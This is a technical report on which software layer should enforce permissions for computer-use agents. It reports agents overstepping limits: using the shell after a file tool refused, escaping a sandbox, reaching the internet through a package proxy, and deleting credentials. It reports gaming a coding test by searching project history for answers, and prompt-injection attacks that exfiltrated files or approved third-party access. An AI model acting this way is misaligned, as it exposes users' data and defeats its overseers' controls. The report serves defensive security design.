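# Which layer of the software stack should enforce permissions for computer-use agents

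## What a permission is and where it can be checked

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the program that runs it, that operates a computer much as a person does, by reading the screen, moving the mouse, typing and running commands. People use these agents to fill in forms, test software and work in old applications that have no interface for other programs. Because an agent can do nearly anything on a computer that its user can do, someone has to decide what it may do, and software has to enforce that decision. That software can sit in the agent's own program, the browser, the operating system, the layer that runs virtual machines, or the network and the remote services the agent reaches through it. Where the software sits affects what it can observe and how easily an agent can bypass it.

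### From screenshot to click

The model never operates the computer directly. A program around it, called the harness, sends it input and carries out the actions it requests. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Computer use tool*, describes the cycle. The developer's application sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request, such as a left click at a pair of pixel coordinates. The application performs the click in an environment the developer controls and sends back the result, usually with a fresh screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions. Claude has 17 actions, including typing, scrolling, dragging and zooming in on small text. It can request several in one reply, which can be enough to complete a multistep operation. The documentation therefore warns developers who want a human to confirm risky steps that the application has to ask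 before each action.

Not all computer-use agents rely on screenshots. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by the interface they use. Some call application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed functions a program offers to other programs, and some type text commands. Others use the graphical interface, which they read either as a screenshot or as a tree of its buttons, fields and labels. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a newer tool for web pages that combines the screenshot with the page's structure.

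In practice one agent often has all of these. Anthropic's sample request, which asks Claude to save a picture of a cat, provides a command line and a text editor as well as the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's developer guide recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write code, which the developer's application then runs in an isolated desktop or browser. One call can then contain loops and conditions as well as clicks. This makes permissions harder to check, because checking a script requires working out what it will do, while a single click is a definite action that can be inspected directly.

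### Why the agent has what its user has

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. Permissions belong to principals, the entities to which a system grants rights and attributes actions. On most computers, a principal is a user account. When somebody opens a program, the operating system normally runs it under that person's account, so the program gets the account's rights without anyone granting them for the specific task. Security engineers call this ambient authority.

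Running with all of the user's permissions is tolerable for a word processor, because its code determines in advance what it will do, but an agent's next action depends on the text it has just read. Under NVIDIA's definition, a computer-use agent has this ambient authority, acting "with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user". *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* (2025) notes that agents on a user's own machine may therefore read or change sensitive files, install software, go online and execute scripts. For example, if the user's browser is logged in to the payroll system, an agent operating that browser has the user's access to payroll.

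By contrast, under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to a small example. A user asks a browser agent to post a comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a site for programmers, saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right set of permissions changes.

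A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions once. An agent's permissions depend on its task, so nobody can list them before the task exists. Once the task is under way, the text one might use to write a new list already includes material from strangers. A separate account with fewer rights limits what the agent can do, but those rights do not change from one request to the next.

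### The reference monitor

The standard for judging any such check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a legitimate user who writes hostile programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and words such as "read" or "execute" in the cells.

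Anderson set three requirements:

- The monitor must be tamper-proof. If a hostile program can alter the check, the check protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for calling the system secure.

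The study describes how a real system failed. On the Honeywell 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. GCOS itself could not count as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 or so instructions were too many for anyone to verify, and testers had already broken into it. The kernels of today's desktop systems, the core programs that control memory, files and devices, run to millions of lines. On a strict reading they are not verifiable either, and "verifiable" has become a matter of degree.

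Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "complete mediation", which is still in use, for the requirement that a system check every access to every object for authority. The requirement also covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They distrusted systems that reuse an earlier approval, because authority can change in the meantime.

Current agents break these rules. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three command-line coding agents. Their access checks were in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused went through the shell instead, the program that runs typed commands. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose assistants and found that all four check file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. An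 attacker who takes over the input processing is therefore well placed to disable the check.

An agent can also avoid a check by acting through somebody else's program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI was training and evaluating agents internally with some safeguards off. Their direct network connections were restricted, but the agents could reach a shared service that supplies software packages and would make outside requests on their behalf. They used it to get onto the internet and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

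A limit's trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the limit to hold. NIST's glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, includes all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox (a restricted environment around the agent), the policy and the reference monitor, and deliberately leaves the model out. A rule that exists only in the model's prompt depends on the model, so it makes the model part of the base again, and Li and colleagues conclude that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a monitor that refuses correctly 99 per cent of the time still leaves an attacker the other one per cent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that training a model to behave well reduces the number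 of successful attacks, but argues that the limit should hold whichever model the agent uses.

### The layers, and what each can observe

A check could go at any of five levels. In the table, "hypervisor" means the software that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems.

| Layer | What it can observe | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program and applications | The user's request, the conversation so far and each action the model asks for; inside an application, its documents and records | A sample program from OpenAI rejects every click outside one particular control on a page |
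| Browser | Sites, page contents, form fields, cookies, web requests | A script from one site tries to read another site's page, and the browser blocks it |
| Operating system | Accounts, processes, files, network connections | A coding agent tries to write outside its project folder, and the write fails |
| Hypervisor | A virtual machine's memory, disks and network traffic, and the folders it shares with the real machine | A program in the virtual machine tries to open a folder that the user never shared, and cannot reach it |
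| Network and remote service | The destination of the traffic; at the far end, the account and the operation requested | A proxy drops a connection to an address that is not on its list of allowed destinations |

The terms in the middle column change from row to row, and most rows have no entry for an event such as "paying a bill". The semantic gap is the difference between what a layer observes and what an action means. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) illustrates it with a harmless-sounding request to investigate a failed software deployment, which at the operating system level becomes file reads, new processes, network connections and the use of credentials. *AgenticOS* (2026) makes the same observation about system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The calls open, write and connect are neutral in isolation, since the same write call can save a tax return or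 destroy one.

An action in the top row of the table can carry less meaning than one further down. A click at screen position (512, 742) belongs to the top row, but it means nothing by itself because the button there might be "Save" or "Delete", and the page may have shifted since the last screenshot. Christodorescu and colleagues call rules about clicks and keystrokes brittle for this reason. They point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to web requests instead. Whatever combination of clicks and keys the agent used, the operation is recognisable in the resulting request, for example as a new comment on a given issue.

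The remote service, which is farthest from the agent, also receives the operation in its own terms, but not information about where the operation originated. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account of the company's own security work, a request from its desktop agent looks to Anthropic's servers like one from any other client. A bank can likewise recognise a payment but have no evidence of whether the account holder wanted it or text on a web page triggered it.

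Some designs try to bridge the gap between an action's meaning and the system calls that carry it out. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes to judge actions by their meaning and enforce the verdict at the system call. This requires trusting more components, including a new kernel for agents, three adapters and a facility for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. Narrowing the gap tends to enlarge the trusted computing base, because somebody has to verify any code that translates between meaning and system calls.

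### Three grades of control over the operating system

How long a limit lasts depends on how much of the operating system the agent controls, and "OS-level access" can mean three things. The agent may have access to the user's session, where it can do whatever that person can do after logging in. It may have administrator rights (on Linux and macOS the account is called root), which let it change system settings, read other people's files and usually switch off security software. Or it may control the kernel, the code that allows or refuses requests from other programs.

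The processor separates the kernel from other software. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the mechanism as a single bit. While the bit is off, a program cannot change the register that fixes which memory it may use. A program can switch the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the system's supervisor program at a planned entry point. An administrator's program still runs with the bit off and must send requests to the kernel, although the kernel allows nearly all of them, on many systems even requests to load new kernel code. Li and colleagues use "Ring 0", the usual name for kernel mode, as a metaphor in their title. The agents they tested had the authority of the user's account, and the paper's criticism is that nothing inside such an agent separates trusted from untrusted instructions.

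An agent can hold each grade either on the host, which is the real machine's operating system, or in a guest, which is the operating system inside a virtual machine. Anderson weighed this choice in 1972, when he proposed exploring both a single secure operating system shared by all users and a small secure program that gives each user a virtual machine.

Where an agent holds a privilege can matter more than how high the privilege is. An agent with an ordinary session on the host can open every file its user can open, while an agent with root in a guest virtual machine can change anything in the guest but reach only the folders and connections shared with it. An agent that controls the guest's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host, whereas one that controls the host's kernel can interfere with most of that machine's own checks. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent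 for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent gained root in the guest. The other four depend on the guest.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks by source into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks from outside. Misuse includes carelessness, such as when a user tells the agent to bypass a check that has become annoying. Misbehaviour means harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

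Outside attackers can use ordinary hacking or prompt injection, which is text that steers the agent to someone else's ends. They can place this text in content the agent reads or in a prompt they give to its user. It works because the harness, as Pirch and colleagues describe it, adds the result of every action to the same list of messages that holds the user's request, and the model receives the whole list as input. Developers cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction in those results, because an agent that reads a manual to learn a tool has to follow the instructions in it. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful instructions from harmful ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

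Models have become much harder to fool. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeds against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses, the success rate rises to 5 to 6 per cent, which is low for a laboratory test but worrying for an agent that reads strangers' documents all day. Some attacks also give the model no sign that anything is wrong. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a ready-made prompt. One of its routine-looking steps told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

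A limit outside the model works against both attacks and mistakes without anyone having to tell them apart, because the agent cannot reach a blocked file in either case. But it does little against misuse by the user if the user can lift it, as most approval prompts allow. It therefore matters who sets a limit as well as which layer enforces it.

### The expense claim

Filing an expense claim is an ordinary office task that tests every layer. An employee has a folder of receipts on a laptop and asks an agent to file the claim through the company's finance website. The agent has to read the folder, work in a browser where the employee is already logged in, enter dates and amounts, upload the receipts and submit the form. One receipt, a PDF from an unfamiliar supplier, contains pale text that a person would overlook. According to this text, the claim also requires sending the files in a neighbouring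 folder to a specified address.

Almost every step here is normal by itself. The agent must open all the receipts, including the poisoned one, and its job requires it to upload files. The destination named in the hidden text might be a site the attacker runs or the attacker's account at a service the company uses every day. Data can also be sent without uploading a file, and OpenAI's guide counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. The agent's access can vary too, from the employee's full session on the laptop to root in a virtual machine that contains only the receipts.

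Anthropic has had to deal with a closely related case. An outside party reported that a malicious file in a Claude Cowork user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a kind of password for programs. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account over a connection that Cowork needs to function.

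## Limits set inside the agent's program and the applications it uses

The harness carries out every action the model requests, so it is the obvious first place to check them. It can ask the user before acting, compare the action with written rules, or pass the decision to a second model, and current products combine these methods. Most published measurements of these checks come from coding agents, but the harness can check a click the same way it checks a typed command.

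### Asking the user first

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because the typical user was a developer who could read a shell command and judge its risk. Within weeks, people were approving requests without much thought, a habit known as approval fatigue. In May 2026, the company reported that users approved about 93 per cent of prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

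Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97 per cent by August. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Better evidence comes from the study it describes of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

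The testers had less to lose in a test environment than people working on their own files, so the overall rate may be too pessimistic. The lower stakes would not explain why the rate fell during a session. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. They seem able to refuse when asked about the whole job, which is an argument for asking fewer and larger questions.

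According to Anthropic, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This kind of supervision requires someone who is watching the agent and understands what it is doing. An office worker who can't read shell commands gains little from a prompt that displays one.

### Rules about named tools

Written rules save the user from answering the same permission prompt repeatedly. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides, explains the format that Claude Code uses. Each rule names a tool and can include a pattern that limits which uses of the tool it covers. A developer might allow `git status`, which only reports the state of a project, but require a prompt before `git push`, which sends the project to a server. The developer might also deny the file-reading tool any access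 to the folder that holds login keys. A default mode applies when no rule matches. If rules from different settings files conflict, the denial takes precedence.

A denial applies only to the tool and pattern it names. The rule about the key folder stops the file-reading tool from opening a key, but the shell command `cat` can still print it. A rule against commands that begin with `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, does not match a script that does the same thing. UT Austin therefore describes such patterns as guardrails against accidents. A rule about folders can also fail, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead to a payroll file elsewhere. The harness has to follow the link before it compares the location with the rule.

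An agent can get around a rule of this kind without bad intentions. In one test by Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI's model used the shell to write a file outside its project folder in all five runs. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the attempt.

Rules that allow actions have the opposite weakness, because people write them too broadly. A rule that lets the agent run Python without asking lets it run any program it can write in Python. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It counted 5 per cent who allowed every command and another 43 per cent whose rules for Python or similar languages allowed nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

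The rules are also stored in files, which can come from strangers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of the same type in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a developer downloads somebody else's project to review it. The project's settings file can name commands for Claude Code to run automatically at certain moments. Claude Code read this file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so a stranger's command could run without the developer's consent. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading or running a project's settings.

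The settings files and the code that loads them are therefore part of the trusted computing base. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents they tested could write to their own settings files when permission checks were off, and Gemini CLI could do so even in a mode that approves only file edits. They did not test whether the programs then adopted the changes.

### Letting a second model decide

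Some harmful actions are hard to describe in a rule beforehand. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest. Even with no attacker involved, an overeager agent tidies the folder but also deletes a file with "old" in its name, which holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

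Claude Code's auto mode is meant to catch such actions by having a model approve or block them in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that cannot change anything run without review, as do actions that the user's narrower rules allow. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the model, including shell commands that no narrow rule covers. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as the one for Python, so that the model reviews those commands too.

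The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier and instructions planted in a web page do not reach it directly. But the classifier also cannot check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

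In May 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode stopped about 83 per cent of overeager actions and blocked about 0.4 per cent of benign commands. The 0.4 per cent figure comes from 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, but the 83 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so a handful of different outcomes would change it noticeably. Anthropic found that the first of the two stages alone would have missed just 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of the benign ones. Adding the second stage therefore reduces wrongful blocks but lets more overeager actions through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

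In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. But those commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, and an outside test with subtler cases had much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic approval in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba. The agents did maintenance work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and a benchmark specified which objects they were allowed to change in each task. Claude Code's checker approved 54 per cent of the actions that went beyond this scope, Qwen Code's 80 per cent and Codex's 93 per cent. The three checkers also blocked between 10 and 37 per cent of the permitted actions.

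These failures occurred mostly because the requests did not state the limits. In one task, the user asked for the deletion of stale files from a range of tickets. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. Of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. After Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request naming the permitted owner, environment and component, the checkers missed between 8 and 26 per cent of the same actions and blocked only 2 to 3 per cent of the permitted ones. The agents also repeated the full tasks with the sentence included, and in 384 runs they proposed no actions outside the scope.

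The checkers lacked a statement of what the user allowed, and using a stronger model did not make up for it. With a more capable checker, Codex missed 82 of 84 actions instead of 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict on any case that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block.

### Policies for each function and purpose

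Somebody has to write that statement, and users who are tired of prompts are unlikely to write one for every task. CSAgent, the access control system from Gong and colleagues, gives the job to the developers of the applications. They write the policies during development, by hand or with the help of a language model, before any user has made a request. The system then works as follows:

1. The developer lists the application's functions, such as a command, an API call or the effect of a button, and sorts them into harmless, conditional and dangerous. A dangerous function always needs special handling, such as the user's confirmation.
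2. For each conditional function, the developer predicts the purposes a user might have and writes rules for each one. If the purpose is to clear out temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is old enough and in a temporary folder. If the purpose is to remove one particular file, the user must have named it, and it must not be critical to the system.
3. When a request arrives, a language model picks the matching purposes from the fixed list while the agent is already planning its work.
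4. Before each action, the agent's framework calls a separate system service. The service finds the policy for that function and purpose and compares its rules with the current facts, such as the file's location. If a rule fails, the service asks the user or tells the agent what was wrong.

When an agent clicks a point on the screen, CSAgent looks up which button is there and which function it triggers, then applies that function's policy. Its tools link buttons to functions by analysing the application's source code, which outsiders often do not have.

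The researchers tested CSAgent on three benchmarks: AgentBench for commands, AgentDojo for API calls and AndroidWorld for graphical interfaces. They report that it blocked more than 99.36 per cent of attacks, added 6.83 per cent to the running time and reduced task completion by 9.33 per cent. The added time was below 5 per cent on two of the benchmarks but 48.46 per cent on AgentDojo, so the 6.83 per cent figure is not a simple average of the three, which would be at least 16 per cent. On AgentDojo, agents under attack completed 35 per cent of their original tasks with CSAgent and 54 per cent without it, largely because CSAgent treated information from email and the web as untrusted. AgentDojo contains real injection attacks, but for the other two benchmarks the researchers paired user requests with actions that did not fit them. This tests whether the policies catch a mismatch, but not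 whether they withstand an attacker who adapts.

A more basic limitation of CSAgent is that Gong and colleagues assume the operating system, the applications and the agent's framework all work as intended, and that only the model is unreliable. The service runs separately, but it checks an action only when the framework calls it, so an attacker who controls the framework can skip the check. Their proof that no unsafe action gets through also assumes a complete policy for every sensitive function, and they concede elsewhere in the paper that nobody can realistically write one.

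### Permissions over resources

CSAgent attaches its rules to functions, so every function that touches the same data needs its own rule. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead, because an agent with a calendar tool can normally access the whole calendar, even if the user only wants to know whether next Tuesday is free.

In AC4A the developer of an application arranges its data as a tree. A calendar has years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in this tree with an action such as read, write or create, and it covers everything below that place. Suppose that the user has granted only permission to read June 2026:

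| What the agent tries to do | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look at 12 June | Read Year(2026)::Month(June)::Day(12) | Allowed, because June contains that day |
| Look at July | Read Year(2026)::Month(July) | Refused |
| Look at June and July together | Read both months | Refused, because July is still missing |
| Add an appointment on 29 June | Create in Year(2026)::Month(June)::Day(29) | Refused, because permission to read does not include permission to create |

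AC4A allows an action only if the user's permissions cover everything the action needs. The same permission works for an API call and for a web page. On a web page, a configuration file links parts of the page to places in the tree, and AC4A hides the forbidden parts before the agent sees them.

AC4A relies on the application to declare which data each action uses. If a calendar declares that a call reads only January but it reads until mid-February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit. On web pages, anything the configuration file does not mention stays visible. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Microsoft's Outlook calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it, and they consider this upkeep the system's biggest practical limitation. The permissions can also be too broad. A user who lets the agent change one appointment also lets it delete any other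 appointment that day, until the user withdraws the permission. The evidence so far consists of two demonstrations, a game of noughts and crosses and a flight booking, which show that the idea works in practice but not how well it resists an attacker.

### One effect, several routes

A permission over data is only useful if every way of reaching the data goes through the check. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers an agent trying to give someone access to a code repository. The dialog box for this has a check, but a command-line program can make the same change through code that nobody thought to protect. The agent might also be able to make the change through an API, a script or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call outside tools.

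Even if all these routes go through one policy, an approval for the dialog box might be reusable for an API call with different default settings, or the repository's name might refer to something else by the time the change goes through. Zhu and Wang therefore divide each action into two steps.

The system first translates the requested action into a standard description of its effect, with ten fields that include who is acting, on what, for whom and for what purpose. It checks this description against the policy, so the decision does not depend on the route the agent takes to produce the effect. If the policy allows the effect, the system issues a ticket that records the exact route, the user's permission, the target's current state and the agent's earlier actions.

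In the second step, the system checks all of this again just before the change becomes permanent. If the agent got its ticket through the dialog box and tries to use it on the command line, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to apply for a new one. The system also refuses the change if the target has changed or the permission has expired. Because the ticket covers earlier actions, the system can block harmful combinations, such as reading a confidential document through one interface and sending it to an outsider through another. If no receipt arrives after the change, the system records the outcome as unknown so that the agent does not, for example, pay the same bill twice.

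The test version covers 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or granting access, each through five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. It gave the intended result in all 1,732 test scenarios. Zhu and Wang worked out that a check on the graphical interface alone would handle 576 scenarios correctly, and that a shared policy for all interfaces, without the tickets and the second check, would handle 1,440. The shared policy would fail when the agent switched routes, when the target changed in the meantime, and when separate permitted actions added up to a forbidden one. Zhu and Wang generated the scenarios themselves, so the results show what each part of the design is for but don't measure how often such failures happen in practice. They have not released the code or the test data.

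The proven guarantee covers only the routes that somebody has declared. A shell that accepts any command cannot be declared, since nobody can say in advance what effects it will have, and Zhu and Wang recommend replacing it with a fixed set of commands or leaving it out. The test version also does not track information that passes through the clipboard, screenshots or shared files. These limits may be acceptable for a company agent with a dozen known operations, but a general computer-use agent usually has a shell, a clipboard and a screen.

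### Why checks here understand more and protect less

The best argument for checks in the harness is that they can take the user's request into account. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a network filter that allows the site for ordinary work would have let the report through. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The role was legitimate, and only the request showed that it was far too powerful for the job.

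The argument against setting limits inside the agent's program is that the check and the agent usually run in the same program, with the same rights. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in today's agents. Eleven worked in essentially the same way, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing ones were protections, such as separate levels of privilege and logs that a program cannot alter. Another 26 existed but depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that the agent could avoid by another path. Most of these findings rest on documentation and design, and experiments covered 25 of the mechanisms. Some of the gaps also matter less because the operating system underneath can still limit memory or separate accounts.

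All three coding agents save the conversation in an unprotected file, and when the researchers inserted a forged entry and resumed the session, all three accepted it as a message from the user. Auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of consent, so a forged message could presumably count as permission, although the researchers did not test this. In tests where the approving model crashed or returned nonsense, both products that have such a model blocked the action every time.

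Even a check in a separate process can be a weak point if it can make exceptions. Claude Code can run commands inside an operating system sandbox, but the process that decides whether to use the sandbox runs outside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get this process to run a command without the sandbox. It describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

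In the expense claim, an approval prompt would probably fail, because the employee expects the agent to upload files and has already approved several uploads. A rule that denies access to the neighbouring folder would stop the file-reading tool but not the shell. Auto mode has a good chance of blocking the transfer, since the employee never asked the agent to send that folder anywhere, but it still relies on a model's guess about what the employee meant. AC4A-style permissions would let the agent read the receipts and create one claim, and would block access to the neighbouring folder through every interface that the developers had connected to the permission check. If the agent also has an ordinary shell, it can open the folder without using those interfaces, so the operating system or a layer outside it has to block access.

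## Limits set by the browser

Any web page can contain code written by a stranger, and a person may have a bank, an email account and an unfamiliar shop open in the same window. Browser makers therefore had to isolate sites from each other long before agents existed. These limits work well against scripts, but an agent inside the browser can carry information from one site to another.

### The origin as the unit of permission

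Browsers attach permissions to origins. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in a page's address. Two pages in different folders of one site share an origin, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site have different origins, as do a company's main site and its webmail if their host names differ.

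Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read pages or stored data that belong to another. The browser labels each script and piece of data with its origin and compares the labels when a script tries to read data. Even if a malicious page manages to embed the user's bank site in an iframe, its scripts cannot read the balance. The policy does not restrict users, who can still copy an order number from one site to another and authorise the transfer by doing so.

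Separate processes add a second barrier. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes how browsers moved from a single process to one per tab, and then towards one per site or frame. A page that exploits a bug to take over its process does not automatically gain access to the memory of the others. A sandbox also keeps web content away from the local device. Before an origin can use the camera, microphone or user's location, the browser asks the user for permission and applies the answer to that origin only.

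For scripts, the browser's check comes close to meeting two of Anderson's requirements. A script has almost no way to reach another site's data except through the browser, and it cannot turn off the check without exploiting a bug. A modern browser fails the third requirement because it is far too large for anyone to verify completely.

### An agent that reads on one site and acts on another

An agentic browser has a built-in AI agent that does the copying and pasting between sites that the same-origin policy leaves to people. The agent reads a page on one origin, keeps the content in its conversation history, and types it into a page on another. The same-origin check never runs because no script has requested another site's data. The agent's requests to both sites also include the cookies that keep the user logged in.

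Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven of these browsers in January and February 2026. Four agents read iframes from other origins: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Gemini in Google's Chrome, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. On Atlas, they made a malicious page steal text from a page embedded in it. They also made an embedded frame, such as an advert, steal from the page around it. The other three agents resisted the simple injections they tried, but had the capabilities that a better injection would need. In such browsers, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Firefox's AI Mode, which receives only the text of a page that the user asks it to summarise, was the least risky of the seven but, the University of Washington notes, also the least capable.

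Wang and colleagues measured how often agents leak data in this way. They paired ten kinds of private page, such as a bank or an insurer, with five kinds of page that an attacker could write on, such as a Reddit thread or a Google form. The agent first did a task on the private page, then a harmless task on the other page, which contained an injected request for the private data. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data requested. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92. Leaks were most common on the forms, where Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs.

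The pages were mostly imitations, and each pairing got only three runs on these two products, so the totals are more informative than the result for any single pairing. The rates are still far above the 0.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the models and attacks differ, and a request to fill in a field may look more like ordinary work than most injections do.

An agent can give away access as well as data. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page said the work was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and told the reader to use the "default positive option". A link led to a consent screen on another origin, where the agent approved a third party's access to the user's account. When asked in a second scenario to finish any outstanding setup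 work, the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs and in none of the 92 runs where the note was harmless. Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. Websites' usual defences against forged requests do not help, because the agent opens and submits the site's own form. The test site did not ask for a password or a second confirmation at the moment of approval, though a real service might.

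Hossen calls the agent a confused deputy, an old term for a program that gets its authority from one party and its target from another without checking that the two belong together. Here, the authority comes from the user's session and the target from the page.

### Google's design for agents in Chrome

Google launched its Chrome agent, auto browse, in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) had described the security design a month earlier. The design extends the origin idea to the agent by giving each task two lists of origins. The agent may read pages from "read-only" origins, and it may also click and type on "read-writable" ones. If an advert in an iframe comes from an origin on neither list, Chrome does not show it to the model. A leak can therefore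 expose only data from the listed origins, and only to the writable ones.

When the planning model tries to visit a new origin, a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. Neither receives web page content, so a malicious page cannot influence them directly. Like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the critic therefore has less context than the agent it supervises. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and repeated failures can return control to the user.

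Some of these parts apply fixed rules, while others depend on a model's judgement:

| Part of the design | What it does | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Origin lists | Limit which sites the agent can read or act on | A model judges relevance, then the browser applies the list mechanically |
| Address check | Restricts web addresses that the model writes to known public ones, so that it cannot hide private data in a link | Fixed rule |
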